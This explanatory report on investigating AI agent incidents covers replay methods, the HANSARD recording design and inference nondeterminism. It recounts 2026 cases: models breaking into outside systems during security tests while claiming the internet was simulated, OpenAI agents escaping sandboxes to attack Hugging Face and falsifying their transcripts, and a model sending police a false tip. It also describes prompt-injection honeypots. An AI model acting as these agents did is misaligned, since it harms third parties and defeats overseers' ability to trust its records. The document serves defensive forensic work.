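In the Cline case, the cause depends on whose computer an investigator is examining. On Cline's side, it was probably a prompt injection attack. For a developer who installed version 2.3.0, it was a compromised dependency. Removing the bad release from the developer's machine would do nothing about the token, and removing Cline's agent would leave the release installed on developers' machines.

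An investigator who stops at the first explanation that fits may therefore fix only part of the problem. If the invoice company found a tampered PDF converter, it should also ask how the tampered version got there. The converter's author may have been dishonest, as with postmark-mcp, or someone may have stolen the author's publishing token. The invoice agent may also have installed the bad version because of an instruction in an email, in which case another such email would undo the repair if the company only replaced the converter.

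A tampered package can also give instructions to an agent. Snyk describes an attack from August 2025 in which malicious versions of Nx, a set of tools for building software, used coding agents already installed on victims' computers. The packages ran Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon Q with their safety checks turned off, and used them to search for credentials and send them out. Because the agents carried out the harmful actions, a transcript alone could make the model look responsible. The operating system's record of which program started which would show that the instructions came from a package's installation script, not from the user.

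## HANSARD: replaying a recorded run to find the cause

Records show the order of events, but that doesn't prove that one event caused another. If the invoice agent read a supplier's PDF at step 12 and uploaded files at step 40, it might have uploaded them even without the PDF. Investigators can test this by rerunning the agent from the same starting point with the PDF removed.

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a design for recording groups of AI agents and investigating them with such replays. The researchers, who work at Greek universities, built no software and ran no experiments, and they call their proposal "an architecture, not a system".

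### What HANSARD would record

The researchers assume that the agents under investigation produce the record, and may have tried to mislead whoever reads it. HANSARD would therefore put recorders, called witnesses, outside the agents' control at five points:

- calls to the model
- tool calls
- messages between agents
- writes to memory
- delegation of tasks to other agents

The witnesses are not agents, so they cannot follow instructions in the text they record. Each witness numbers its entries, so if the tool witness's log skips from entry 811 to 813, entry 812 is missing. Each witness also chains its entries together with hashes, as Stoyanov and colleagues did with snapshots, and repeatedly publishes a hash of its log to a separate log that nobody can edit.

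The numbering works only for channels that have a witness. If the invoice company's PDF converter opened its own network connection, the traffic would bypass all five points and leave no gap in the numbering. To limit this problem, the operator would sign and publish a "readiness profile" before the agents start work. The profile would list the channels with witnesses, the known channels without them, and the records the operator will keep for replays. Investigators could then distinguish evidence that nobody planned to collect from evidence that has disappeared.

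HANSARD would join entries into a graph as they arrive. Its nodes would include people, agents, passages of context, tool calls, memory entries and files, and its links would show possible influence, such as an agent having read a note. Each passage would get a permanent label showing its source. The graph would include an agent's explanation of its own actions but would not treat it as a cause, because such explanations are unreliable.

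Anything in a long context might have influenced any later action, so the graph would soon have far too many links. HANSARD would discard unlikely links by comparing the wording of passages and actions and, if investigators have the model's weights, by measuring which passages the model attended to. These checks only help investigators choose which links to test. Under HANSARD's rules, a link counts as evidence of a cause only after replays without the suspected passage.

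The graph could also raise alarms while the agents work. One alarm would go off when an agent saved text from an untrusted source to its memory without a recorded check, as the invoice agent might have done with the stranger's address. The system could then hold the agent's next action until a person approved it.

### Restoring a run and changing one factor

For replays, HANSARD would keep a "determinism capsule" with the sampling settings, the random seed, hashes that identify the model version, and every tool response. A company can use the general method without the rest of HANSARD if it has a good snapshot and transcript:

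1. Restore a snapshot from before the suspected cause, in a sandbox with no route to real systems.
2. Replace the tools with simulated ones that return the recorded results and send nothing out.
3. Run the agent many times with nothing else changed, and count how often it misbehaves.
4. Change one factor, such as the model version, a package version or a document, and run it the same number of times.
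5. Compare the two rates.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes open-source software for this kind of test. At any step, the software can replace an action, a tool result, part of the context or the model, or it can have the same model decide again. Shah tested it only on small artificial examples with known causes.

Step 3 is easy to skip, but it provides the control. Without it, a company that removed the PDF and saw no leak might credit the removal, even though the agent might not have leaked the files a second time anyway. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses such a control to score how well AI models diagnose failed agent runs in a simulated retailer's back office. The diagnosing model picks one step and proposes a different action. The software restores the state before that step, checks that every earlier tool result is identical, and runs the agent five times with the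 new action and five times with the original one. The study included only failures that repeated reliably, yet the agent still succeeded in 3.5% of control runs. The best of 13 models proposed actions that raised the success rate 51 percentage points above the control, but five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model. These results suggest that models can help investigators choose what to test.

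The choice of snapshot matters because the agent may already have copied the stranger's address into its notes, where it would remain after investigators removed the PDF. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) recommends restoring a state from before the event, or changing the history and the stored state together. It also lists a control in which investigators substitute harmless text of the same length. Replacing the suspect PDF with an ordinary invoice would be a fairer test than deleting it, because an agent with no invoice to process has a different task.

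The simulated tools are also hard to build, because an agent that runs again may ask for something that is not in the recording. In a small test by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 52 of 56 calls in the new runs had diverged from the recorded path. The simulation may therefore need a working copy of the accounting system, not just a list of recorded answers. An agent may also behave differently if it notices the simulation.

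The company has to run the real PDF converter, since that is the tool under suspicion, and simulate everything the converter might contact. If the company replayed the converter's recorded output instead, changing the converter's version could have no effect. A converter that copies every file by itself would probably do so in every run, so a few runs of each version could be enough. Testing an agent would take more runs because its decisions vary much more.

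### Fifty replays for each explanation

Suppose the invoice company restores a snapshot from the morning of the leak and runs the agent 50 times (an invented figure) to test each explanation.

| What the company runs | Leaks in 50 runs | Likely range of the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything as recorded | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| Old version of the PDF converter | 41 | 69% to 90% |
| Harmless PDF in place of the suspect one | 1 | 0.4% to 10% |

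The last column gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated with Wilson's formula. The old converter made no visible difference, but with only 50 runs per condition, it might still lower the leak rate by up to about 13 points, so the new converter could have contributed a little. Replacing the suspect PDF cut the rate from 80% to 2%. HANSARD would accept the PDF as a cause if the low end of the 95% interval for this drop, about 66 points here, was above a threshold that the investigators state in their report.

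On these figures, the PDF was almost certainly necessary for the original leak. The agent would leak about 80 times in 100 runs with the PDF and about twice in 100 runs without it, so at least 78 of the 80 leaks would not have happened without the PDF. The company should still read the transcript of the one leak that happened without the PDF, because it may show the model misbehaving without any attacker.

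The provider had also released a new model version the week before, so the company tests the old version too before it decides whether to call the incident a prompt injection and delete the PDF.

| | Suspect PDF | Harmless PDF |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 40 leaks in 50 | 1 leak in 50 |
| Old model | 3 leaks in 50 | 0 leaks in 50 |

The PDF adds 78 points to the leak rate with the new model but only 6 with the old one. The attack worked because the model had changed. The company should therefore tell the provider, whose other customers may have the same weakness, and search the mailbox for earlier PDFs of the same kind, since the old model may have ignored several of them.

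Testing one factor at a time gives a confusing answer about how much each contributed. Removing the PDF lowers the rate by 78 points and restoring the old model lowers it by 74, which adds up to 152, although the whole rate is only 80%. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, solves this by averaging over the order in which the factors are added:

- Starting from the old model and harmless PDF, the suspect PDF adds 6 points and then the new model adds 74.
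- In the other order, the new model adds 2 points and then the suspect PDF adds 78.
- The PDF's average is (6 + 78) / 2 = 42 points, and the model's is (74 + 2) / 2 = 38.

The two shares add up to 80. Shah's software estimated such shares correctly in an artificial example where two steps caused a failure only in combination. The shares do not show who is to blame, because replays cannot reveal that the stranger meant to steal the invoices and the provider did not.

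The old model may also be unavailable. Anthropic's API reference page, *Create a Message*, listed an end-of-life date of November 30, 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A customer who switched to a newer model and began investigating that December probably could not have run the bottom row of the table.

Small samples are weakest when nothing happens. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of runs, the chance of never seeing it in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives two useful formulas:

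- highest plausible rate after n runs without a leak = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
- runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one leak = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

If 50 runs produce no leak, the true rate could still be as high as about 5.8%. At that rate, an agent that processed 200 invoices a day would leak about 12 times a day. It takes 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs.

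Moderate effects are also easy to miss. If the original leak rate is 80%, comparing 50 runs of each version gives an 80% chance of detecting a drop only if the new rate is about 54% or lower. Detecting a drop to 70% with the same probability would take roughly 290 runs of each version. The company should alternate between the versions it is comparing. If it ran all the controls on Monday and all the changed runs on Tuesday, an overnight update to the provider's servers could look like an effect of the PDF.

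### When several agents share an act

Removing one factor at a time doesn't reveal the cause if several agents can do the same thing. Suppose the invoice company has three identical agents, A, B and C, and A leaked the files. When investigators replay the run without A, B leaks them instead. The leak also recurs when they remove only B or only C, so none of the three appears to matter. Sardianos and colleagues use the term "attribution laundering" for cases where agents spread an act among themselves to avoid blame, and they designed two measurements to expose it.

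The first compares removing all the agents with removing each one alone. Let v be the drop in the leak rate when investigators suppress an agent or a group. The "synergy residual" is

ρ = [v(all agents) − sum of v(each agent alone)] / v(all agents)

Suppose the leak recurs in every replay with all three agents, in 98% of replays without A, 97% without B, 99% without C, and none when all three are removed. Removing A, B or C alone lowers the rate by 2, 3 or 1 points respectively, while removing all three lowers it by 100, so ρ = (100 − 6) / 100 = 0.94. A value near 1 means that the group was decisive but no single agent was. If the agents had worked in a chain, with A reading the files, B packing them and C sending them, removing any one would have prevented the leak, and ρ would be (100 − 300) / 100 = −2.

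To identify which agent caused the leak in the original run, investigators would make the other agents repeat what they actually did. B and C sent nothing that day, so the replay keeps them from stepping in when A is removed. Removing A then stops the leak, which makes A a cause. Investigators would also report that they had to fix the behavior of two other agents to show this. They would search only up to a stated number of agents, and finding no cause within that limit would not clear anyone.

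This is a sensible way to look for a cause when agents can replace each other, but a high ρ is not evidence of intent. Companies often run several identical agents so that one can take over if another fails, and Sardianos and colleagues admit that this ordinary redundancy can produce the same reading on their early-warning indicator as laundering. Removing all the agents also prevents nearly any harm they can do, so the first term in the formula is almost always large. The researchers have not calibrated ρ, and nobody knows how it behaves in systems that are partly redundant and partly a chain.

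HANSARD also limits what investigators may claim from each kind of evidence.

| Tier | Evidence | Permitted claim |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | An account pieced together from the transcript | A hypothesis |
| E1 | A sealed and complete record from one witness | What the record shows, and advice on repairs |
| E2 | E1, plus replays with stated uncertainty | A cause |
| E3 | E2, confirmed by independent witnesses in other organisations | That a named person or company is accountable |

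Without sealed records, every finding stays at E0. The invoice company's harness wrote its own transcript, so even 200 careful replays would support only a hypothesis. This rule is reasonable if the agent could have altered the transcript. It seems too strict for a company that had been sending its logs to a separate machine, because a fall from 40 leaks to 1 is much stronger evidence than reading the transcript.

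The researchers have not worked out how much the five witnesses would slow the agents down or how much computing time the replays would need. They describe the question of when a replay is valid as the largest gap in the design. The answer depends partly on how much a model's behaviour varies by itself.

### Why identical inputs give different outputs

Some of the variation comes from the random choice of tokens. Anyone who controls the serving software can remove this variation by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always pick the most likely token, or by fixing the seed that determines the random choices.

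The rest comes from rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives a simple example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but adding 0.1 after the subtraction gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many customers together in a batch, and it divides up the additions differently depending on the batch's size. The invoice agent's next action can therefore depend on how many other customers are using the same model at that moment.

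The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and everything after that token may change too. Thinking Machines Lab asked a model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 responses. Then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. For an agent, one such switch could lead to a different tool call, and the two runs would then have different information.

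Thinking Machines Lab then made the server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The change increased the time for one set of requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for a similar option in SGLang, a widely used program for running models. SGLang also lets users set a seed for each request, so that random choices repeat too.

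These methods can slow down everyone on the server. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 11 requests together, and output fell from 931 to 415 tokens a second when only one of them needed to be repeatable. They propose generating text at normal speed, checking only the requests that must be repeatable, and rolling back when the check finds a mismatch. *CoRun* (2026) puts the loss from the usual methods at up to 74% of a server's output, and proposes padding batches to a fixed size instead. The slowdown has since become much smaller. In *Detent*, published in November, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) fix only the few settings that depend on the batch and tune them for the expected traffic. Their system took 4% to 17% longer per token than normal serving.

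The guarantees are narrower than the word "deterministic" suggests. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) define it to mean that the same model, set-up, prompt and starting random state always produce exactly the same scores for every possible next token, however the server divides up the work. They tested four deterministic configurations of SGLang and vLLM, another serving program. Three passed every test with a Llama model, but all four failed some tests with a Gemma model. Their own program passed all 5,488 comparisons and has a computer-checked proof, but is slower than the normal modes of SGLang and vLLM.

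All of this work requires control of the server, which the invoice company lacks because it rents its model. Anthropic's reference page lists neither a seed nor a temperature among the settings a customer can send. OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, says that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting. Microsoft offers a seed for some hosted models but warns that answers may differ even when the seed and the reported system version are the same. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, and none of the four comparisons matched. A server they controlled reproduced all 34 calls. Four comparisons is a very small sample, and the hosted service may have ignored the seed.

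The restored computer can also differ from the original in ways that a hash does not reveal. In another experiment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp replayed fixed actions, with no model involved, in a test environment whose tools failed at random. The restored snapshots had the same hashes as the originals, but the replays differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. Five restored copies always agreed with one another, so an investigator who compared only the copies would have missed the problem. The snapshots had not saved the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, and saving it removed every difference. A copy of a program's full memory would normally include this position, but a copy of its files might not.

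Whether a replay counts as faithful also depends on what investigators compare. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the recorded code from 71 failed agent runs in a simulated set of apps. With the original settings, 42 runs matched in every respect they checked. When they reset the random numbers before each step, 68 did. Most of the difference came from printed messages about when login tokens expired. When they compared only the databases and test results, 66 runs matched with the original settings and 70 with the reset. The invoice company cares about which files left and where they went, so it could ignore a changed expiry time in a log, unless the agent had read it and reacted to it.

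### Can anyone replay an agent incident?

Arthur's *Incident Response and Forensics for AI Agent Security Events* (2026), a guide from a company that sells tools for monitoring agents, advises investigators to work by examining recorded evidence, "not by replaying the attack", because the same input may not trigger the same behaviour twice.

This is a good argument against relying on exact replay, which requires every step to match the original. But investigators can still estimate how often a behaviour recurs, because that only requires the restored agent to misbehave about as often as the original would have in the same situation. The invoice company's 50 control runs, for example, don't need to match the recorded run word for word. Pakhomov and Nijkamp make the same distinction, and ask investigators to say which kind of replay they need and to measure whether they achieved it.

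Arthur's own procedure depends on repeating the failure, because the company is supposed to confirm that "the failure case now passes" before the agent returns to work. If the invoice agent leaks in 80% of runs and the repair did nothing, a single run would still be clean one time in five, but five runs in a row would all be clean only about 3 times in 10,000.

The objection is stronger when the provider may have changed the model since the incident. As Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out, a company that rents a model can replay only against the components it controls. Replays then measure how the agent behaves now, which may differ from how it behaved in the original run. Sardianos and colleagues say that the rates may be impossible to estimate for hosted models that change without notice, and that investigators should then not claim to have found a cause. If the daily tests with fixed questions,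 which can reveal drift, had given the same results since the incident, the company would have some reason to trust the replays.

Replay can also fail because the control runs produce no leak. The leak may happen only once in a hundred runs, or the snapshot may lack whatever caused it. The company can then restart from later points in the recorded run, keeping the earlier steps as they happened. Suppose the agent never leaks in 50 runs that start just before it writes the stranger's address in its notes, but leaks in all 50 that start just after. Shah's rule is to look for the last step at which letting the agent decide again still changes the outcome. Here the agent takes that step when it writes the note, so the company should examine what the agent had read by then, not the upload that followed.

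## Anthropic's 2026 incidents: decoy environments and what the agent believed

In summer 2026, Anthropic ran replays like these on its own models. Four of the models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, although Anthropic had told them they had no internet access. The company first blamed the test set-up. Six weeks later, after rerunning the models from points inside the recorded runs, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly.

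### Four tests that reached the internet

The incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside company, built the exercises. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, the prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The prompts did not specify which systems the model could attack.

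| Model | What it did | What it wrote about the systems it attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Broke its own target by accident, tried eight times to give up, then got into a third party's machine | Part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software; 15 outside systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model then used | Simulated |
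| Internal research model | Lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule, then broke into a neighbouring system | Simulated, until it recognised a real company |

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond its exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case from the UK AI Security Institute's testing, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so it did not get online through a misconfiguration.

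### How Anthropic changed its verdict

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a fault in how the model itself tends to behave). Mythos 5 and the research model had repeatedly written that the internet was simulated, and Anthropic took these statements at face value. On September 9, it withdrew that view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs from their statements alone. It now blamed biased reasoning (reading evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and recklessness (pursuing a task even when this could harm somebody).

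The runs had ended long before, so the researchers worked from stored transcripts and the models' weights. They read each model's reasoning and examined its internal activity. They also cut transcripts off partway, then either asked the model a question or edited the text and let the model continue. In the longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the tool results. A customer who rents a model could not do all of this.

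Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and not acceptable, then decided it was probably in a simulation. The researchers later showed each tool result from the run separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In about 1% of its actions during the run, the model had clearly said the systems were real. This gap probably exaggerates the model's bias toward concluding it was in a simulation, because it had been falsely told there was no internet access and the fresh copies had not.

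The edited reruns are better evidence. The researchers restarted from the point just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package and added signs that the systems were real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns both with and without the added signs. An honest mistake about the setting would not explain this, because the model should then have stopped more often as the evidence improved.

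| Model | Change to the transcript | Kept going without the change | Kept going with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | About 45% | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | About 45% | 0% by the same route, though 22% looked for a simulated one |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | 69% | 67% |
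| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system refusing access | 69% | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 69% | 0% |
| Research model | An invented company name in place of the real one | 94.5% | 100% |

Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real but assumed it had permission. Its behavior therefore changed when it was refused permission, but not when it was given clearer evidence that the company was real. Mythos 5 also responded to a reminder of which systems were in scope, but only briefly. It stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it read, and in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A rule at the start of a 30-hour run may therefore have little effect by the end, which is a good reason to enforce limits in the network as well as in the prompt.

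The research model's result fits the July account least well. Anthropic had praised this model for stopping on its own when it recognised a real company, and suggested that more advanced models might be responding more appropriately. But when the researchers reran it from that moment for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns. The original stop was therefore mostly luck, which one recorded run could not have shown. If each further ten actions gave the model an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If it tended to make the same choice every time, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

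The researchers reran the exercise with the same model after adding instructions for ending the task without a penalty if the environment had failed. In every rerun, the model quit within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 had also tried to quit, but another misconfiguration made the command fail. A working way to quit is a simple precaution for any agent that may face an impossible task.

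The new conclusion is better supported than the old one, but Anthropic was still investigating itself. It used AI models to classify most of the answers. Its tools for reading the model's internal activity found only weak signs that Mythos 5 doubted its own statements, and Anthropic considers them inconclusive. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript and given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access for a separate investigation.

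### Running a suspect agent in a decoy

An edited transcript starts the model in the middle of its own misbehaviour, so it may continue partly because it had already begun. In a decoy environment, investigators can observe the agent from the beginning. They give it simulated services, false targets and credentials that open nothing real, then change one feature of the setting at a time and compare its choices. The false credentials are especially useful because no legitimate task requires them, so any attempt to use them is worth investigating.

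The invoice company could build a fake mailbox and accounting system, fill them with invented suppliers, and put a useless administrator password in an old setup script. It could then run the agent in four settings. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of uploads.

| Setting | Planted instruction | Tampered PDF converter | Disposition of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect PDF, with everything else as it was | Uploads | Uploads | Uploads |
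| The same invoice without the hidden text | None | Uploads | Uploads |
| The suspect PDF, with a fixed script choosing the actions instead of the model | None | Uploads | None |
| A different task, with clean documents and different tools | None | None | Uploads |

The third row separates the converter's behavior from the model's. The script opens the PDF and prepares the payment but never calls for an upload, so anything that leaves the machine must come from the software. The last row matters most for identifying a disposition, because a disposition of the model should appear in other settings, not just with one mailbox. Drift would appear in the same rows as a disposition, so the company would have to repeat the runs with the earlier model and settings to tell them apart.

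Real results will be less clear-cut than the table. A tampered converter may do nothing unless it reaches a real server, as postmark-mcp did. A disposition may also appear only under a particular kind of pressure. Anthropic tested its models extensively before release, but never with a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. The decoy should therefore reproduce the difficulty the agent faced as well as the services it used.

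Anthropic built decoys of this kind after the incidents. An AI "auditor" simulated the surroundings, wrote the messages from other people and tried to elicit bad behaviour. The three scenarios were a capture-the-flag exercise that nobody could solve within the rules, programming jobs that required leaving a sandbox, and a simplified copy of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident.

| Share of runs with | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
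|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm in the capture-the-flag exercise | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| An attempt to leave the sandbox | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| An attack on the simulated Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Mythos 5 misbehaved in both security exercises and ordinary programming, as one would expect if it had a disposition to misbehave. In Anthropic's own chart, the older Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox in 70% of runs, so Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 did worse than every other production model throughout is not quite right.

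The zeros in the last row would mean little if no model would attack in this scenario. Anthropic also ran a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in settings that encourage cheating for a higher score, and that version attacked in 38% of runs. Investigators who see no misbehavior in a decoy need a similar check, ideally with an agent they know will misbehave.

Anthropic looked for the cause of this disposition in Mythos 5's training and found no single one. However, it had left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting failure, partly because employees found the version without them more usable, and it now considers this a mistake. A copy trained with a broader set of such exercises had an average score of 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. A company that rents its model cannot retrain it this way.

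### Decoys for catching strangers' agents

"Honeypot" more often means a decoy placed on the open internet to attract attackers and record what they do. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, runs one to find out how often AI agents attack computers. The decoy imitates a badly protected server that accepts logins through SSH, the usual way to control a computer remotely.

Nearly all the visitors are ordinary scripts, so Palisade needs ways to spot a language model among them. Its server uses prompt injection against attackers by including instructions in its replies that a script ignores and an agent may follow. If a visitor follows the first instruction, the server sends a second one meant to make it reveal its prompt. Palisade also measures how quickly the visitor responds, because scripts, people and language models tend to take different amounts of time.

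*LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes 8,130,731 attacks over about three months, of which eight, or about one in a million, potentially came from AI agents. By June 2026, Palisade Research's dashboard for the project, also called *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 interactions. The early rate is a poor guide to how common such agents are now, and it counts only agents that fell for the planted instructions on one kind of server.

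More recent decoys have captured agents in greater detail. *Proof Over Prediction*, from the security company Zenity, describes an attacker who used hijacked infrastructure to run an AI agent against a French shopping site. Repeated retry commands suggested that a person was steering the agent, which had instructions to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. The victim of an ordinary break-in never sees such instructions.

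Even so, an internet decoy would not help the invoice company explain its own uploads. The decoy records whichever agents arrive, and its operator cannot restart them, change their models or remove a document from their context. It might show that strangers were using AI to steal invoices, but not that one of them had reached the company's agent.

### Tests taken for reality, and reality for a test

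An agent that suspects a test may behave better than usual, so a clean result from a decoy can be misleading. It may also behave worse, because it assumes that nothing it damages is real. Anthropic's simulated exercise produced many cases of the second kind. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only in runs where they had correctly stated that the environment was a simulation. Their severe-harm rates of 31% and 33% may therefore be weak evidence of how they treat real companies.

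Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent suspects a simulation in 60% of decoy runs, does harm in half of those and does none in the rest. Its overall rate in the decoy is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 30%

If the agent mistook real work for a simulation only once in 200 tasks, the same reasoning would predict harm in 0.25% of real tasks.

This estimate is reassuring only if the agent forms its belief before acting on it. The Mythos 5 evidence suggests that a model can instead adopt whichever belief lets it finish the task. If so, the belief would appear in real work whenever a task became difficult, and 0.25% would be far too low. One possible cause, according to Anthropic, is that many training settings are simulated, so models may have learned to assume a simulation when they are unsure.

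It is safer to give an agent the same limits in real and decoy environments, and to say which systems it may touch without relying on whether they are real. Telling the agent that everything is real would remove one excuse for recklessness, but it would be false in a decoy, and an agent that noticed might discount the next such statement.

Investigators can also make the decoy more realistic. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and Ho, 2026) describes tests in which Google researchers put tempting opportunities to scheme into coding tasks in the company's own alignment research code. Gemini models did not scheme without prompting, but they sometimes did when the prompt encouraged them to be goal-directed or aware of their situation, or gave them a hidden goal. The models seldom suspected a test, and when they did, it was usually because of those added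 prompts. An investigator who pushes an agent hard to see whether it will misbehave may therefore make it suspect a test.

Google tested Gemini 4 Argon more recently, in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in settings built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The result is encouraging about sabotage, but it does not rule out the kind of recklessness that Anthropic found, which involved no attempt to defeat monitoring.

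Looking for mentions of a test in the model's reasoning helps, but a model that mentions none may still have suspected one. Dragan and Popa also describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A model could plausibly learn to leave out suspicions about tests in the same way.

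### Incidents found weeks or months later

Anthropic began its search on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and found the first three incidents the next day, but the earliest dated from April. It had managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January and came to light only in August.

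Less serious events can take just as long to find. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to the Associated Press story in Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the instructions, which forbade logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The model claimed to remember someone who matched "the description", although the page contained no description.

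Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website among four kinds of unintended action. It rates these actions as much less severe than the break-ins and does not name the organisations involved. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. The police had marked the tip as spam and never investigated it, but they called the delay unacceptable.

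By then only stored records could help, and a company that relied on Claude Code's default 30-day deletion would have lost them six weeks earlier. Among outside parties, the police still had the tip, but a website that keeps its access logs for a month would already have deleted the relevant entries.

Preserved records are useful only if someone can search them. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and missed a set of transcripts that included the January break-in. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for review by a Claude model. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic published that result on September 9, nearly three weeks before it found the police tip. It had been searching for break-ins, and the tip, a polite message in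 a public form, did not resemble one.

The suspect model's reasoning can also mislead whoever reviews it. When Anthropic tested an AI monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's talk of a simulation had convinced it that nobody would be harmed. It flagged about 50% when the researchers removed the reasoning and left the tool calls and results. The monitor did catch the research model's incident, but probably only because that model had written that it had reached a real company. The invoice company should therefore have its transcripts reviewed twice, once with the agent's reasoning and once without it.

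## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: evidence the agents had altered

A second reading of a transcript helps only if the transcript is accurate. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Some of these agents had also learned to put false results into their own transcripts, so investigators had to work partly from records that the agents had tried to change.

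About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an inquiry conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI's own technical report, published on the same day, August 26, found that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

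### Separate sandboxes, one shared server

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a capture-the-flag test in which an agent must use a particular security flaw in a program to reach the flag. Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet access, but to install software, they could all reach the same copy of Artifactory, a server that stores software packages. Agents could create folders on the server and see one another's activity there. An agent stuck on its task put a request for help in the name of a folder, and others found it and replied in the same way.

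Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on this message board came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper about the test and believed that an automated grader would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face partly to find out how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts for cheating, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

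Separate sandboxes do not isolate agents that can all write to the same service. If the invoice company ran its invoice agent and a customer-service agent in different containers but gave them a shared notes folder, cutting off the first agent would still leave its messages there for the second to read. This happened at OpenAI on July 19, when agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the server and used them to regain administrator access.

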